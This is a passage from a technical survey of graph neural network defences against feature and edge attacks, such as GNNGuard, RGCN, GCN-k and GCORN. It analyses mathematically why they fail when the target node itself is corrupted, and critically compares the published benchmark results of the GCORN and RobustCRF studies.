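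Several later methods also adjust residual connections, but most target deep networks rather than corrupted features. *Deep Graph Neural Networks via Posteriori-Sampling-based Node-Adaptive Residual Module* (Zhou, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method that learns a separate residual strength for each node and layer. With the features of all validation and test nodes removed, a GCN scored 57.3% on Cora, a GCN with ordinary residual connections 76.8% and the new method 77.3%. Residual connections help here because a missing feature vector adds no false information, so the test does not show how the method would handle noise.

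*Curriculum-Enhanced Residual Soft An-Isotropic Normalization for Over-smoothness in Deep GNNs* (2023) includes tests with noisy features at different depths on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed. In *Graph Adversarial Diffusion Convolution*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) keep APPNP's squared penalty but modify the smoothing term, subtracting from Â a multiple of the similarity between nodes' features. They add Gaussian noise to every node and train on the noisy graph, which is a different problem from corruption that appears on a few nodes after training.

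*Adaptive Initial Residual Connections for GNNs with Theoretical Guarantees* (Shirzadi, Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan, 2026) presents the most recent of these designs. The design improved accuracy considerably on several heterophilic graphs, for example from 59.5% with GCNII to 77.0% on Texas, but all the paper's experiments use clean features.

There are reasons to expect the adaptive residual to do badly on corrupted features. One version computes each node's residual strength from that node's features, so an attacker who controls the features also controls how much of them the network keeps. The other version sets the strength by PageRank, a measure of how central a node is. An attacker cannot change this strength by editing features, but the network cannot adjust it when features are corrupted either. With the best settings for Cora, 90% of nodes give their own features a weight of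 0.7 in every layer.

Shirzadi and colleagues also prove that a simplified, linear version preserves the rank of the feature matrix at any depth. Differences between nodes therefore never vanish completely, but this also applies to differences caused by corruption.

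## Weighting neighbours by attention or similarity

When a node disagrees with its neighbours, AirGNN assumes that the node's own features are wrong. GCN-Jaccard and GNNGuard assume that the neighbour is wrong, or that the edge to it is false, and reduce the neighbour's weight. RGCN and GCN-k also reweight neighbours, by different rules. Of the four defences that reweight neighbours, all but RGCN compare features, which a feature attack can corrupt.

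### Why GAT's attention is not a defence

In GAT, which Veličković and colleagues introduced in 2018, node i gives neighbour j the score

LeakyReLU(pᵢ + qⱼ),

where pᵢ depends only on i's vector and qⱼ only on j's. LeakyReLU keeps positive numbers and multiplies negative ones by a small constant. A softmax then turns the scores of the neighbours and of node i itself into attention weights that sum to 1.

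Training chooses p and q to classify the labelled nodes well, and nothing in the loss penalises giving a large weight to an unusual neighbour. The score also cannot compare two nodes, because all of i's neighbours share the same pᵢ and LeakyReLU preserves order. The neighbour with the highest q therefore gets the most weight, whatever i's features are.

An attacker who controls node j can therefore raise qⱼ and gain influence over all of j's neighbours at once. If a node and its four neighbours all have a score of 0, each has a weight of 0.2. Raising one neighbour's score to 3 increases its weight to e³/(e³ + 4) = 0.83, whereas a plain average would keep it at 0.2. GAT usually combines several sets of scores, so the attacker would have to raise most of them.

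Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found in *Robust Graph Convolutional Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* that GAT was the most accurate of three networks on clean Cora and CiteSeer, but that its accuracy dropped rapidly when they added random edges.

### RGCN: less weight for uncertain neighbours

Zhu and colleagues proposed RGCN, which Geisler and colleagues tested under the name RobustGCN, in 2019. Each node's Gaussian distribution has a mean vector μ and a vector of variances σ, one for each entry of the mean. The first layer computes both from the node's features x:

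μ = ELU(xW_μ) and σ = ReLU(xW_σ).

ELU is a smoother relative of ReLU that allows negative values, and W_μ and W_σ are learned weight matrices. Each later layer first computes an attention weight for every entry of every node,

αⱼ = exp(−γσⱼ),

and then aggregates the means and variances, with sums over node i and its neighbours:

- μᵢ ← ELU( Σⱼ (αⱼ ⊙ μⱼ)/√(dᵢdⱼ) · W_μ )
- σᵢ ← ReLU( Σⱼ (αⱼ ⊙ αⱼ ⊙ σⱼ)/(dᵢdⱼ) · W_σ )

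The symbol ⊙ means entrywise multiplication. The weights are squared in the second line because multiplying a random variable by a constant multiplies its variance by the constant's square. RGCN draws a vector from each node's final Gaussian and uses it to classify the node. The training loss also includes a penalty that keeps the first layer's Gaussians close to a standard normal distribution.

Zhu and colleagues set γ to 1. A neighbour with variance 0.2 then has an attention weight of e^(−0.2) = 0.82, and one with variance 2 has a weight of 0.14, about a sixth as much.

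This protects a node only if corruption raises the variance. Zhu and colleagues plotted the average first-layer variance of nodes attacked by Nettack and found that it rose with the number of changed edges. But the averages lie between about 0.14 and 0.26, so the corresponding weights fall only from 0.87 to 0.77. As the formulas are written, the first layer does not use edges, so changed edges could affect these variances only by changing the parameters the network learns when it is retrained.

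Changed features do affect the variance directly, but they can lower it as well as raise it. Each variance is a weighted sum of the features passed through ReLU, so an attacker can make a corrupted node look more certain by adding words with negative weights in W_σ. If standard normal noise replaces a node's features instead, each weighted sum is negative half the time, and ReLU turns it into a variance of zero. The noisy node therefore gets the maximum weight of 1 in about half of its entries.

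### Cutting edges between dissimilar nodes

GCN-Jaccard, the defence that Wu and colleagues proposed alongside their attack, deletes suspicious edges before training, namely those whose ends have a Jaccard similarity of zero. For two papers with binary word features, this similarity is the number of words they share divided by the number of words that occur in at least one of them.

The idea came from inspecting attacked graphs. In one example on Cora-ML, Nettack removed an edge between a target and a neighbour with a similarity of 0.113 and added edges to two papers that shared no words with the target. The margin is small, since a similarity of 0.113 was enough to make that neighbour an obstacle to the attack. Wu and colleagues also had a GCN learn edge weights on an attacked graph, and most edges between dissimilar papers received low weights. Deleting those edges beforehand achieves much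 the same with no extra parameters.

Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGuard*, moved the comparison inside the network and repeated it in every layer. GNNGuard can be added to most GNNs. For node u and neighbour v, it computes the cosine similarity of their current vectors,

sᵤᵥ = hᵤ·hᵥ / (‖hᵤ‖ ‖hᵥ‖),

which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. If N neighbours have a similarity other than zero, the weights are

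- αᵤᵥ = (sᵤᵥ / Σ s) · N/(N + 1) for each neighbour, and
- αᵤᵤ = 1/(N + 1) for the node itself.

A small learned function then sets some edge weights to zero. According to *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, the published code cuts edges with a cosine similarity below 0.1. Finally, GNNGuard mixes each edge's weight with its weight from the previous layer, in learned proportions, so that the graph does not change too abruptly between layers.

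### GCN-k: adding a graph of similarities

Seddik, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2021) started from unreliable edges in *Node Feature Kernels Increase Graph Convolutional Network Robustness*. They analysed a GCN with random weights on a large random graph with two classes. If the edges carry no information about the classes, aggregation destroys the information in the features too. The main direction of variation in the aggregated vectors is then uncorrelated with the labels, however informative the features were.

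Their remedy, GCN-k, adds a second set of weights based on feature similarity. A layer computes

H′ = φ( (εÂ + (1 − ε)N(K ∘ Â)) HW ).

K holds the inner product of every pair of feature vectors. For binary features, this is the number of words the two nodes share. Multiplying K by Â entry by entry, written K ∘ Â, keeps only the pairs that an edge connects. N divides each entry by the square roots of the two nodes' row sums, much as a GCN divides by the square roots of their degrees. By default ε is 0.5, so the two sets of weights count equally.

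A node shares all its words with itself but only a few with its neighbours, so the kernel shifts weight towards the node's own features, which helps when edges are false.

### A corrupted neighbour and a corrupted target

Suppose a target paper has four neighbours, and every paper has 16 words and five links, including one to itself. Neighbouring papers share four words, so their cosine similarity is 4/16 = 0.25. If an attacker replaces all 16 words of one paper with words that none of its neighbours contain, its similarity to each neighbour falls to 0.

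If the attacker corrupts a neighbour, GNNGuard works as intended. The neighbour's weight falls from 0.2 to 0, and the target and its three clean neighbours get 0.25 each.

If the attacker corrupts the target's features, all four clean neighbours look dissimilar to it, so N is 0 and the target's weight on itself is 1/(0 + 1) = 1. GNNGuard then uses only the target's corrupted features and ignores its clean neighbours. GCN-Jaccard deletes the same four edges, with the same result.

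To compare the methods, suppose that a clean vector gives the correct topic a lead of 1 and a corrupted vector gives it a lead of −3. After one aggregation, the target's lead is:

| Method | Corrupted neighbour | Corrupted target |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| GCN-Jaccard | 0.92 | −3.00 |
| GNNGuard | 1.00 | −3.00 |
| GCN-k, ε = 0.5 | 0.59 | −1.40 |
| RGCN, if corruption raises the variance from 0.2 to 2 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
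| RGCN, if the variance stays at 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The undefended GCN gets the label right in both cases. The similarity-based methods improve on it when a neighbour is corrupt but fail when the target itself is corrupt. GCN-k fails less badly because half of its weighting does not depend on similarity. Raising the kernel's share to 0.8 worked well against added edges in deeper networks, but here it would lower the lead for a corrupted target to −2.36.

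RGCN does equally well in both cases because it weights each node by its own variance rather than by comparing it with other nodes. A corrupted target with a high variance loses weight in its own aggregation, while its clean neighbours keep theirs. This is the right response to a direct feature attack, but it depends on the variance rising, which the attacker can prevent.

GNNGuard's second layer may make the failure less severe. Hidden vectors tend to be more alike than lists of words, so some edges may regain their weight. If the four similarities in that layer are equal and GNNGuard averages the old and new weights equally, the clean neighbours get 0.1 each and the target gets 0.6, so the corrupted features still dominate. In GCN-Jaccard, edges cannot regain weight because the method deletes them permanently.

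### Smaller changes and noise on every node

An attacker does not have to replace every word. If a neighbour gains nine words that the target lacks, its cosine similarity falls only from 0.25 to 4/√(16 × 25) = 0.20, and its weight in GNNGuard falls from 0.20 to 0.17, so most of the corruption still reaches the target. The attacker could also add words that the target does contain, which would increase the neighbour's weight.

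When the target changes slightly, the weights may not change at all. If its similarity to all four neighbours falls from 0.25 to 0.125, each similarity is still a quarter of the total, so each weight stays at 0.2. The weights change suddenly once the similarities fall below 0.1.

Reaching that point by adding words would take 85 additions, slightly more than the largest budget in Liu and colleagues' Nettack experiment. Deleting words can require far fewer changes. If the target shares the same four words with every neighbour, deleting three of them lowers every similarity to 0.07 and isolates the target in the first layer. An attacker with a budget of five flips would then have two left to mislead the classifier, and these would act on a vector with a weight of 1 instead of 0.2.

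On Cora, GNNGuard almost always cuts a node off from its neighbours if the node's features are replaced with standard normal noise. Cora has 1,433 features, so the cosine similarity between the noise and any fixed vector has a typical size of 1/√1,433 ≈ 0.03, well below the cut-off of 0.1. GNNGuard should therefore protect clean nodes from noisy neighbours but leave the noisy nodes to rely on their own noise, whereas AirGNN's strength is in helping the noisy nodes. On ogbn-arxiv, which has only 128 features, the typical size is 0.09, and about 13% of similarities between noise and a neighbour's features would exceed the cut-off by chance.

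Similarity weighting does worse when every node is noisy. Two Cora papers that each have 18 words and share three have a cosine similarity of 0.17. Adding noise of scale 0.5 to the raw features reduces this to about 0.01, give or take 0.03. GNNGuard would then cut nearly every edge in its first layer, even though averaging over neighbours reduces such noise.

### What the experiments changed

The published tests say little about these failures, because most of them changed only edges:

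| Source | Networks tested | What the attacks changed |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | RGCN, GAT | Edges only |
| Wu and colleagues | GCN-Jaccard | Edges or features, with edges more effective |
| Zhang and Zitnik | GNNGuard, GCN-Jaccard, RGCN, GAT | Edges only |
| Seddik and colleagues | GCN-k | Random edges, plus random feature noise on PubMed |

Wu and colleagues attacked the usual 40 targets and retrained the network on each attacked graph. Without a defence, the network labelled at most 5% of the targets correctly under any attack. With GCN-Jaccard, it labelled 60% to 77.5% correctly on Cora-ML and 77.5% to 82.5% on CiteSeer. Clean accuracy hardly changed, falling from 80.9% to 80.7% on Cora-ML.

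Zhang and Zitnik let Nettack change as many edges at each target as the target had neighbours, again with retraining. These are the shares of targets that kept their correct labels:

| Network | Cora | CiteSeer | ogbn-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 25.0% | 17.5% | 23.5% |
| GAT | 24.5% | 26.5% | 21.0% |
| RGCN | 21.5% | 23.0% | 24.5% |
| GCN-Jaccard | 52.5% | 43.5% | 30.5% |
| GCN with GNNGuard | 70.5% | 72.0% | 42.5% |

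GAT and RGCN did about as badly as the undefended GCN, apart from a small advantage on CiteSeer. Zhu and colleagues found RGCN consistently more accurate than GCN and GAT under Nettack, but the attack budgets explain much of the difference between the two results. Zhu and colleagues attacked only nodes with more than ten links and changed at most five edges directly at each, so most of a target's neighbours were still genuine.

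Much of GNNGuard's success comes from removing edges entirely. When Zhang and Zitnik left out this step, the GCN's result on ogbn-arxiv fell from 42.5% to 35.0%. Leaving out only the mixing between layers lowered it to 40.5%. Edge removal is therefore the most useful component under a structural attack, and it is also the component that isolates a corrupted target.

Even against changed edges, these gains shrink when the attacker knows the defence. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* designed attacks specifically for each of seven defences, including GCN-Jaccard, GNNGuard and RGCN, and found that most of the defences did little or no better than an undefended GCN. Only one of the seven papers that introduced these defences had discussed changed features.

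### GCN-k with noisy features

Seddik and colleagues ran the one experiment in this group that measures the effect of feature noise separately. They added Gaussian noise to PubMed's features, with a variance set as a multiple of each feature's own variance. They did this both with the original edges and after adding as many random edges as the graph already had:

| Noise variance | GCN, original edges | GCN-k, original edges | GCN, added edges | GCN-k, added edges |
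|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0% | 74.7% | 60.6% | 71.3% |
| 0.5 times | 72.8% | 73.9% | 58.2% | 68.1% |
| 1 times | 68.4% | 66.8% | 55.4% | 63.4% |
| 5 times | 42.4% | 39.1% | 38.3% | 38.7% |

With the original edges, GCN-k has no clear advantage at any noise level, and the differences under noise are within the variation between runs. With added edges, it gains 8 to 11 points until the noise makes feature similarities useless. Seddik and colleagues conclude that the kernel still helps under moderate feature noise. This holds for graphs with many false edges, where the kernel repairs damage from the edges rather than from the noise.

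Abbahaddou and colleagues nevertheless present both GCN-k and RGCN as defences against feature attacks. The claim for RGCN rests on the idea that its variances absorb any abnormal change. Zhu and colleagues also wrote that their method could be applied to changed features, but they did not test it on any.

### Similarity based on structure

A defence can avoid the failure with corrupted targets by comparing nodes on something that a feature attack cannot change. Zhang and Zitnik did this for a different reason, to make GNNGuard work on heterophilic graphs. They described each node by the small patterns of edges around it, such as triangles and stars, and compared these descriptions instead of features. On synthetic graphs with 1,000 nodes and no features, this raised one GNN's accuracy from 45.0% to 77.5% when edges had been changed.

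A feature attack would not change structural similarities, so a corrupted target would keep its neighbours, but a corrupted neighbour would also keep its weight. In the example with four neighbours, equal structural similarities would give GNNGuard the same lead as the GCN, 0.20, in both cases.

In *Entropy defense-by-restore*, Lai and Zhou (2025) combine the two kinds of similarity in a variant of GNNGuard and add edges to nodes with few neighbours. They report better accuracy than three earlier defences on four datasets. The structural part could prevent a corrupted target from losing all its neighbours, but Lai and Zhou designed the method to remove false edges and restore deleted ones.

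Another recent method, *GJDNet*, still relies on node features. It projects them into several smaller spaces, computes cosine similarities in each and filters out neighbours with extreme values. This limits how much a false edge can affect the whole vector, but if the target node's own features are corrupted, the method would still compare its neighbours with those corrupted features.

Such comparisons are better suited to the attack in *PEANUT* (Kohli and Sikdar, 2026), which adds new nodes after training and leaves the existing features alone. By default, the new nodes' features are all zero, so they have no features in common with any paper, and a similarity filter should cut them off. The new nodes would be much harder to filter out if an attacker gave them features copied from genuine papers.

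## The published comparisons set side by side

Each paper tested its defence with its own attacks, budgets and datasets, so the reported accuracies are hard to compare. Two studies tested several of the defences under the same conditions. Abbahaddou and colleagues ran both, one to evaluate GCORN (a 2024 conference paper) and the other to evaluate RobustCRF (November 2024). Although four researchers worked on both studies, GCORN is the most accurate network on Cora under PGD in the first and less accurate than an undefended GCN in the second.

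### Design

The two studies have a lot in common. Both trained networks with two rounds of aggregation for 300 passes through the data, at the same learning rate, and averaged ten runs. Both used the published training and test sets, except on CS, where they drew 20 training nodes per class and 1,000 test nodes at random. Both took their attacks from DeepRobust, an open-source library, and set PGD to a "perturbation rate" of 15%. These are the main differences:

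| | GCORN study | RobustCRF study |
|---|---|---|
| Defences | GCN-k, AirGNN, RGCN, Parseval regularisation, GCORN | RGCN, GCORN, NoisyGNN, RobustCRF |
| Feature attacks | Noise of scale 0.5 and 1.0, PGD, Nettack | Noise of scale 0.5, PGD |
| Datasets | Cora, CiteSeer, PubMed, CS, part of ogbn-arxiv | The same five and Texas |
| Length of hidden vectors | 16, or 512 on ogbn-arxiv | 16 |
| Features | Normalised | No normalisation mentioned |
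| After the two GCN layers | A small neural network | No further network mentioned |

Using the same architecture for every defence makes a comparison fairer in one respect, but can handicap a method. Abbahaddou and colleagues ran AirGNN for two rounds to match the other networks. Liu and colleagues ran it for ten, and in their experiments the extra rounds repaired noisy nodes. Abbahaddou and colleagues also tuned GCORN and Parseval regularisation for each dataset, but mention no such tuning for AirGNN, GCN-k or RGCN.

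### Results of the GCORN study

These are the attacked accuracies in per cent:

| Attack | Dataset | GCN | GCN-k | AirGNN | RGCN | Parseval | GCORN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, 0.5 | Cora | 68.4 | 69.2 | 73.5 | 71.6 | 72.9 | 77.1 |
| | CiteSeer | 57.8 | 62.3 | 64.6 | 63.7 | 65.1 | 67.8 |
| | PubMed | 68.3 | 71.2 | 70.9 | 71.4 | 71.8 | 73.1 |
| | CS | 85.3 | 86.7 | 87.5 | 88.2 | 87.6 | 89.8 |
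| | ogbn-arxiv | 68.2 | 52.8 | 66.5 | 63.8 | 68.3 | 69.1 |
| Noise, 1.0 | Cora | 41.7 | 46.3 | 53.7 | 52.8 | 55.3 | 57.6 |
| | CiteSeer | 38.2 | 45.3 | 49.8 | 43.7 | 51.2 | 57.3 |
| | PubMed | 60.1 | 62.3 | 62.4 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 65.8 |
| | CS | 69.9 | 73.2 | 76.7 | 76.2 | 78.7 | 81.3 |
| | ogbn-arxiv | 66.4 | 46.6 | 62.7 | 63.0 | 66.1 | 67.3 |
| PGD | Cora | 54.1 | 58.3 | 68.2 | 62.5 | 68.6 | 71.1 |
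| | CiteSeer | 52.3 | 59.6 | 59.3 | 61.9 | 62.1 | 65.6 |
| | PubMed | 66.1 | 67.3 | 70.8 | 69.5 | 68.9 | 72.3 |
| | CS | 71.3 | 74.1 | 76.3 | 76.6 | 77.3 | 79.6 |
| | ogbn-arxiv | 67.5 | 49.9 | 55.7 | 63.6 | 67.6 | 68.1 |
| Nettack | Cora | 60.9 | 64.2 | 66.7 | 63.4 | 67.5 | 68.3 |
| | CiteSeer | 55.8 | 71.7 | 67.5 | 70.8 | 69.2 | 77.5 |
| | PubMed | 60.0 | 65.8 | 69.2 | 71.7 | 68.3 | 70.8 |
| | CS | 55.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 | 71.7 | 75.8 | 78.3 |
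| | ogbn-arxiv | 49.2 | 53.3 | 56.7 | 52.6 | 55.8 | 55.8 |

GCORN has the highest accuracy in 18 of the 20 rows. The exceptions are both Nettack results, on PubMed and ogbn-arxiv.

Over the 15 rows for noise and PGD, GCORN is on average 8.5 points more accurate than the GCN. Parseval regularisation, an older and simpler method that uses a penalty to push the weights towards orthonormality, is 5.8 points more accurate than the GCN, which is about two-thirds of GCORN's gain. These results support limiting how much the weights amplify a change more than they support GCORN's particular way of doing so.

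Label propagation, which ignores features, scores 68.0% on Cora. Under PGD, AirGNN and Parseval regularisation score about the same, and GCORN scores 3 points higher. Under the stronger noise, every network in the table scores at least 10 points lower than label propagation.

The study also tested GIN, which adds up neighbours' vectors without dividing by degree. An undefended GIN scored 61.4% on Cora under PGD and 54.5% under the stronger noise, compared with 54.1% and 41.7% for the undefended GCN. Switching from GCN to GIN helped about as much as RGCN did. Orthonormal weights raised GIN's accuracy further, to 69.5% and 66.7%, so in this study they helped both architectures.

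For node classification, the study gives clean accuracies only on Cora, 79.2% for the GCN and 78.8% for GCORN. GCORN lost 1.7 percentage points to the milder noise and 7.7 to PGD, while the GCN lost 10.8 and 25.1. On the other four datasets, the reader cannot tell how much of any lead existed before the attack.

A smaller experiment on whole-graph classification does include clean accuracies. On three collections of molecules and proteins, GCORN and the GCN were within a point of each other on clean data, and GCORN was 6.8 to 8.7 points more accurate under PGD. This is good evidence for GCORN, though the experiment compares it only with a GCN that has no defence.

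### How many Nettack runs?

The Nettack rows are less precise than the others. Abbahaddou and colleagues describe ten runs for every experiment, but the Nettack figures look like averages of three. With 40 targets, one label changes the score by 2.5 points, so if two runs agree and a third differs by one label, the standard deviation is 1.4 points. The reported standard deviations are all 1.4, 2.5, 2.8, 2.9, 3.8 or 5.2, and three runs on 40 targets could produce each of these values, allowing for rounding.

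If so, each figure is based on 120 attacks. GCORN's lead over Parseval regularisation on Cora would be one surviving label (82 against 81), as would RGCN's lead over GCORN on PubMed (86 against 85). The gap between GCORN and the GCN on CiteSeer would be 26 labels, which is still convincing. The study does not give the budget for Nettack, so these rows are hard to compare with Nettack results elsewhere.

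### The dataset changes the ranking

Averaging over both noise levels and PGD, these are the gains over the undefended GCN in percentage points:

| Defence | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | CS | ogbn-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN-k | 3.2 | 6.3 | 2.1 | 2.5 | −17.6 |
| AirGNN | 10.4 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 4.7 | −5.7 |
| RGCN | 7.6 | 7.0 | 2.8 | 4.8 | −3.9 |
| Parseval | 10.9 | 10.0 | 2.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| GCORN | 13.9 | 14.1 | 5.6 | 8.1 | 0.8 |

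On ogbn-arxiv under PGD, the undefended GCN scores 67.5%, which is higher than RGCN, AirGNN and GCN-k and only 0.6 points below GCORN. Someone who tested only on this dataset would conclude that three of the five defences hurt performance and that the other two add little or nothing.

GCN-k's poor result probably has little to do with attacks. Its accuracy is 52.8% under the milder noise, which barely affects the other networks on this dataset, so it was probably about that low on clean data too. AirGNN's accuracy falls from 66.5% under the milder noise to 55.7% under PGD, so the gradient attack does hurt it. The same attack, computed for the GCN, does almost no damage. AirGNN may have a real weakness to PGD, or the attack may have failed on the GCN.

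The RobustCRF study makes the second explanation more likely. On the same part of ogbn-arxiv, PGD at the same nominal rate reduced a GCN's accuracy from 60.4% to 50.2%. This GCN was less accurate on clean data than the GCORN study's GCN was under attack, probably because its hidden vectors had 16 entries instead of 512. Under PGD, NoisyGNN (50.3%) and RobustCRF (50.1%) had about the same accuracy as the undefended GCN.

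### The same attacks in the RobustCRF study

Both studies tested the GCN, RGCN and GCORN on four datasets, under noise of scale 0.5 and PGD at 15%. In each cell, the accuracy from the GCORN study comes before the accuracy from the RobustCRF study:

| Attack | Dataset | GCN | RGCN | GCORN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, 0.5 | Cora | 68.4 / 77.9 | 71.6 / 67.6 | 77.1 / 76.3 |
| | CiteSeer | 57.8 / 66.7 | 63.7 / 59.8 | 67.8 / 67.8 |
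| | PubMed | 68.3 / 73.6 | 71.4 / 61.9 | 73.1 / 72.4 |
| | CS | 85.3 / 88.9 | 88.2 / 90.7 | 89.8 / 88.3 |
| PGD | Cora | 54.1 / 76.4 | 62.5 / 68.5 | 71.1 / 73.3 |
| | CiteSeer | 52.3 / 67.6 | 61.9 / 64.6 | 65.6 / 69.1 |
| | PubMed | 66.1 / 74.9 | 69.5 / 73.4 | 72.3 / 74.5 |
| | CS | 71.3 / 86.9 | 76.6 / 90.8 | 79.6 / 87.1 |

In the GCORN study, GCORN ranks first, RGCN second and the GCN third in all eight rows. In the RobustCRF study, the best model depends on the dataset. Under both attacks, it is the undefended GCN on Cora and PubMed, GCORN on CiteSeer and RGCN on CS. RGCN is last on the three citation networks.

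The two studies report similar accuracy for GCORN under attack, with a difference of at most 3.5 points in seven of the eight rows and 7.5 points on CS under PGD. The results for the GCN, which has no defence, differ more. Its accuracy is higher in the RobustCRF study in every row, by between 3.6 and 22.3 points. Much of GCORN's apparent benefit in the GCORN study therefore depends on a weak baseline that the same group did not reproduce.

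Random variation between runs cannot account for the 22.3-point difference. On Cora under PGD, the GCN's standard deviation was 2.4 points in the GCORN study and 0.7 in the RobustCRF study. Averaging ten runs divides these by √10, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.8 points in the difference.

### Possible causes of the disagreement

Feature scaling is an obvious possible explanation for the discrepancy. The GCORN study normalised the features. If the RobustCRF study did not, the same noise would have been much weaker relative to the features.

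After two rounds of aggregation, noise of scale 0.5 shifts a typical Cora paper's raw features by about 4% of their norm in any given direction. If normalisation means dividing each paper's features by their sum, the shift rises to 64% of the norm. Standardising each feature to unit variance instead would give vectors with a norm of about 38, so the noise would be weaker relative to the features than it is with raw features.

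A change in feature scale would explain why the GCN lost 10.8 points to noise in the GCORN study and only 2.8 in the RobustCRF study, and it would make PGD milder too. It does not explain the results for the other networks. GCORN lost about the same amount to noise in both studies, 1.7 and 1.6 points. RGCN lost 10.0 points in the RobustCRF study and ended up less accurate than in the GCORN study, although weaker noise should have helped it too. Perhaps the feature scale differed between networks within a study, for example because their code came from different sources. Abbahaddou and colleagues took the code for RGCN from DeepRobust and the code for most of the other baselines from its original authors.

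The GCORN study's own results are also inconsistent. In an appendix, Abbahaddou and colleagues combined noise of scale 5.0 with an attack that changed 10% of the edges. The GCN scored 76.7% on Cora, compared with 68.4% under noise of scale 0.5 alone and 41.7% at scale 1.0, the strongest setting in the main table. The combined attack should not have been the mildest of the three. The scale probably meant something different in the appendix. The combined test may have used different training data, but that would hardly reverse the order.

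The combined attack also gives the only results in either study for GNNGuard and GCN-Jaccard under feature noise:

| Dataset | GCN | GCN-Jaccard | GNNGuard | RGCN | Parseval | GCORN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 76.7% | 76.7% | 61.0% | 78.1% | 77.6% | 79.8% |
| CiteSeer | 68.7% | 71.5% | 65.0% | 68.9% | 70.9% | 74.2% |
| PubMed | 47.0% | 49.4% | 40.3% | 51.2% | 49.7% | 53.9% |
| Cora-ML | 63.3% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 59.7% | 65.4% | 77.4% |

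GNNGuard scores below the undefended GCN on all four datasets. One would expect this when noise has made nearly all nodes look dissimilar, because GNNGuard compares their features. But the edges were also changed, so the effect of the noise cannot be isolated.

Training settings could also contribute. Abbahaddou and colleagues placed a neural network after the GCN layers, and this network can amplify a perturbation further. If the RobustCRF study did not add one, its undefended GCN would have had fewer layers that could amplify a perturbation.

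Both studies specify their PGD attack poorly. They cite a 2019 method by Xu and colleagues that attacks edges, where a 15% rate naturally means that the attacker may change 15% of the edges. For continuous features, 15% could mean a limit on the change to each number, a share of the features' norm or a share of the entries. Neither study states which, or gives the number of steps and their size. The two attacks may therefore have differed in strength, even though both are labelled "PGD, 15%".

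Abbahaddou's 2025 thesis reprints both tables with the same numbers, and neither chapter discusses the disagreement. In the thesis's notation, the GCORN chapter scales standard normal noise by ψ, while the RobustCRF chapter gives the noise a variance of ψ. At ψ = 0.5, the RobustCRF noise therefore has a standard deviation of 0.71 rather than 0.5, which makes it 41% stronger. If the experiments followed this notation, the disagreement is worse, because the GCN lost less accuracy under the stronger noise.

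The benchmark in *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) avoids part of the problem by multiplying the noise in each feature by that feature's standard deviation in the training set, so rescaling a feature rescales its noise too. In the raw Cora features, a typical word has a standard deviation of about 0.11, so noise of scale 0.5 is roughly 4.5 standard deviations. Stating the noise in standard deviations would have made the two studies much easier to compare.

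### When PGD does less damage than noise

In the GCORN study, PGD is more damaging than noise of scale 0.5 in all 30 combinations of network and dataset. In the RobustCRF study, PGD is less damaging than noise in 15 of 25 combinations. In one extreme case, RGCN's accuracy on PubMed is 61.9% under noise and 73.4% under PGD. Since PGD searches for harmful changes and noise does not, PGD's budget in the RobustCRF study must have been much smaller, or its search must have worked badly.

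Texas is the clearest sign of a problem, because four of the five networks were more accurate after PGD than before it:

| Network | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 51.4% | 53.0% |
| RGCN | 51.6% | 60.8% |
| NoisyGNN | 48.9% | 53.0% |
| RobustCRF | 61.1% | 62.2% |
| GCORN | 59.7% | 59.7% |

GCORN's average accuracy and standard deviation are identical with and without the attack. A network that assigns nearly every node to the largest class could produce this result. That class contains about 55% of the nodes in Texas, so an accuracy near 60% is little better than always predicting it.

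The weak attack limits what the RobustCRF study can show about GCORN. When an attack does little, networks that were more accurate at the start tend to stay ahead. On Cora the GCN leads GCORN by 2.8 points on clean data and by 3.1 under PGD, so nearly all of its lead existed before the attack. In each cell below, clean accuracy comes first, followed by the points lost to noise and to PGD:

| Network | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | CS |
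|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 80.7 (2.8, 4.3) | 70.4 (3.7, 2.8) | 78.2 (4.6, 3.3) | 89.2 (0.2, 2.3) |
| RGCN | 77.6 (10.0, 9.2) | 69.9 (10.1, 5.3) | 75.6 (13.7, 2.2) | 92.1 (1.3, 1.3) |
| GCORN | 77.8 (1.6, 4.5) | 71.7 (3.9, 2.6) | 76.0 (3.7, 1.5) | 88.9 (0.6, 1.9) |
| NoisyGNN | 81.0 (2.5, 4.8) | 70.4 (3.5, 3.3) | 78.1 (4.5, 3.1) | 91.5 (0.4, 2.7) |
| RobustCRF | 80.6 (2.4, 4.2) | 70.3 (2.1, 2.4) | 78.2 (3.8, 3.0) | 88.2 (−0.1, 2.6) |

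GCORN loses slightly fewer points than the GCN in five of eight comparisons and slightly more in three, and the difference never exceeds 1.8 points. The study contradicts the large gains reported in the GCORN study, but it does not show that orthonormal weights make a network less robust. A stronger attack might still reveal a larger difference between GCORN and the GCN.

RGCN's lead over the GCN on CS under attack also comes more from its higher clean accuracy than from its defence. The lead is 2.9 points on clean data and 3.9 points under PGD.

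### Differences and standard deviations

Many of the gaps in these tables are small, and the standard deviations help separate real differences from chance. In the GCORN study, GCORN leads Parseval regularisation by 2.5 points on Cora under PGD, with an uncertainty of about 0.7, so the difference between the trained networks is real. GCORN's lead of 0.6 points over the GCN on ogbn-arxiv has an uncertainty of about 0.45 and could easily be due to chance.

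In the RobustCRF study, NoisyGNN is at most 0.7 points more accurate than the undefended GCN under attack on the three citation networks. RobustCRF's gains over the GCN on these networks under PGD are 0.03, 0.3 and 0.3 points. Its only clear gain is 1.6 points, with an uncertainty of about 0.4, under noise on CiteSeer. On CS, RobustCRF is less accurate than the GCN under both attacks.

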